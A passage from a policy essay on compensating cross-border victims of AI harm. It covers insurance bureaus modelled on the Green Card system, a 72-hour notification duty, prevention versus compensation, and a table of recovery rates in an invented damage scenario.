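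National insurance schemes could work across borders without a full liability treaty. The Green Card system has done this for motor insurance since 1953 and now covers almost 50 countries. If a Polish driver injures someone in Spain, the Spanish insurers' bureau can handle the claim and recover the money from the Polish side. A hospital harmed by a foreign AI system could likewise apply to an AI insurance bureau in its own country and language. The Green Card system runs largely on agreements between insurers' associations, so American and Chinese insurers could join an AI version more easily than their governments could ratify a treaty. An AI version would need laws that made the insurance compulsory and extended it to damage abroad, and its cover would still be limited.

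A **duty to notify** is probably the easiest proposal to agree on. New York's RAISE Act sets a reporting window of about 72 hours, and GCSP notes that aviation, nuclear power and public health already have comparable rules. A treaty would also require notifying foreign governments whose systems an AI agent had entered. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach at least 29 days after recording it, so a 72-hour rule would have required the warning at least 26 days earlier.

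The treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents is a good precedent for an AI notification treaty. It took effect one month after states adopted it in September 1986, and both the United States and China joined within two years, although China has stayed out of the nuclear liability conventions. An AI notification treaty would not compensate victims, but they would learn from the notifications that they may have a claim.

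### Should prevention come first?

One could argue that governments should not spend scarce negotiating time on compensation. Cass-Beggs and colleagues give priority to preventing catastrophes because the harm could be enormous and might come within a few years. They also think a shared interest in avoiding disaster makes agreement on safety somewhat easier than agreement on other AI issues. Druzin and colleagues add that a state's duty to protect life already applies while companies are designing AI systems and still applies after humans have lost control of one.

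The economic argument for prevention is also strong. If an accident costing $10 billion has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, the expected loss is $100 million a year. A safety rule that halved the chance would cut that loss by $50 million. A treaty that paid victims 30 cents on the dollar would shift $30 million of the loss to someone else, but it would not reduce the total unless it also made developers more careful.

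But prevention will sometimes fail. Scholefield and colleagues describe tests of dangerous capabilities as an immature science and cite the UK AI Security Institute's statement that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. Governments that permit the tests and the public releases accept some risk on behalf of people abroad, who have no vote in the decision.

If negotiators could conclude only one agreement, it should be about prevention, but some measures serve both prevention and compensation. An insurer that could lose 1 billion dollars has good reason to inspect a developer's test environment, and a warning sent within 72 hours can limit the damage and help victims make claims. National governments can introduce insurance and warning requirements without waiting for the safety negotiations to finish.

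### The invented example with partial agreements

In the invented example, the company can pay 2 billion dollars of the 10 billion in damage. The table assumes that any new cover is added to that 2 billion, that victims can prove their claims, and that there are four other frontier developers.

| Arrangement | Recovery if the company's agents caused the damage | Recovery if an unknown person used an open-weight model |
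|---|---|---|
| Duty to notify only | 20 cents on the dollar | Nothing |
| $500 million bond that pays when industry-wide losses pass a set level | 25 cents | 5 cents |
| $1 billion of compulsory insurance in the twenty states | 30 cents, or 20 if the company sells nothing there | Nothing |
| Shared liability in State A, up to $500 million for each other developer | 40 cents | Nothing |
| Shared liability in State A without a limit | 100 cents, if the other four can each pay $2 billion | Nothing |

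Shared liability would pay the most compensation, but State A would have to pass a law making its own companies pay foreigners. If the law covered only State A's residents, the twenty states would again recover 20 cents. The twenty states could set up the insurance requirement without State A's consent.

The bond would pay something even if nobody could identify the attacker, because investigators would only have to show that AI had caused the losses. Five cents on the dollar would still be 500 million dollars, enough to cover a claims commission's fixed payments for deaths and serious injuries and most of its fixed payments to small businesses.
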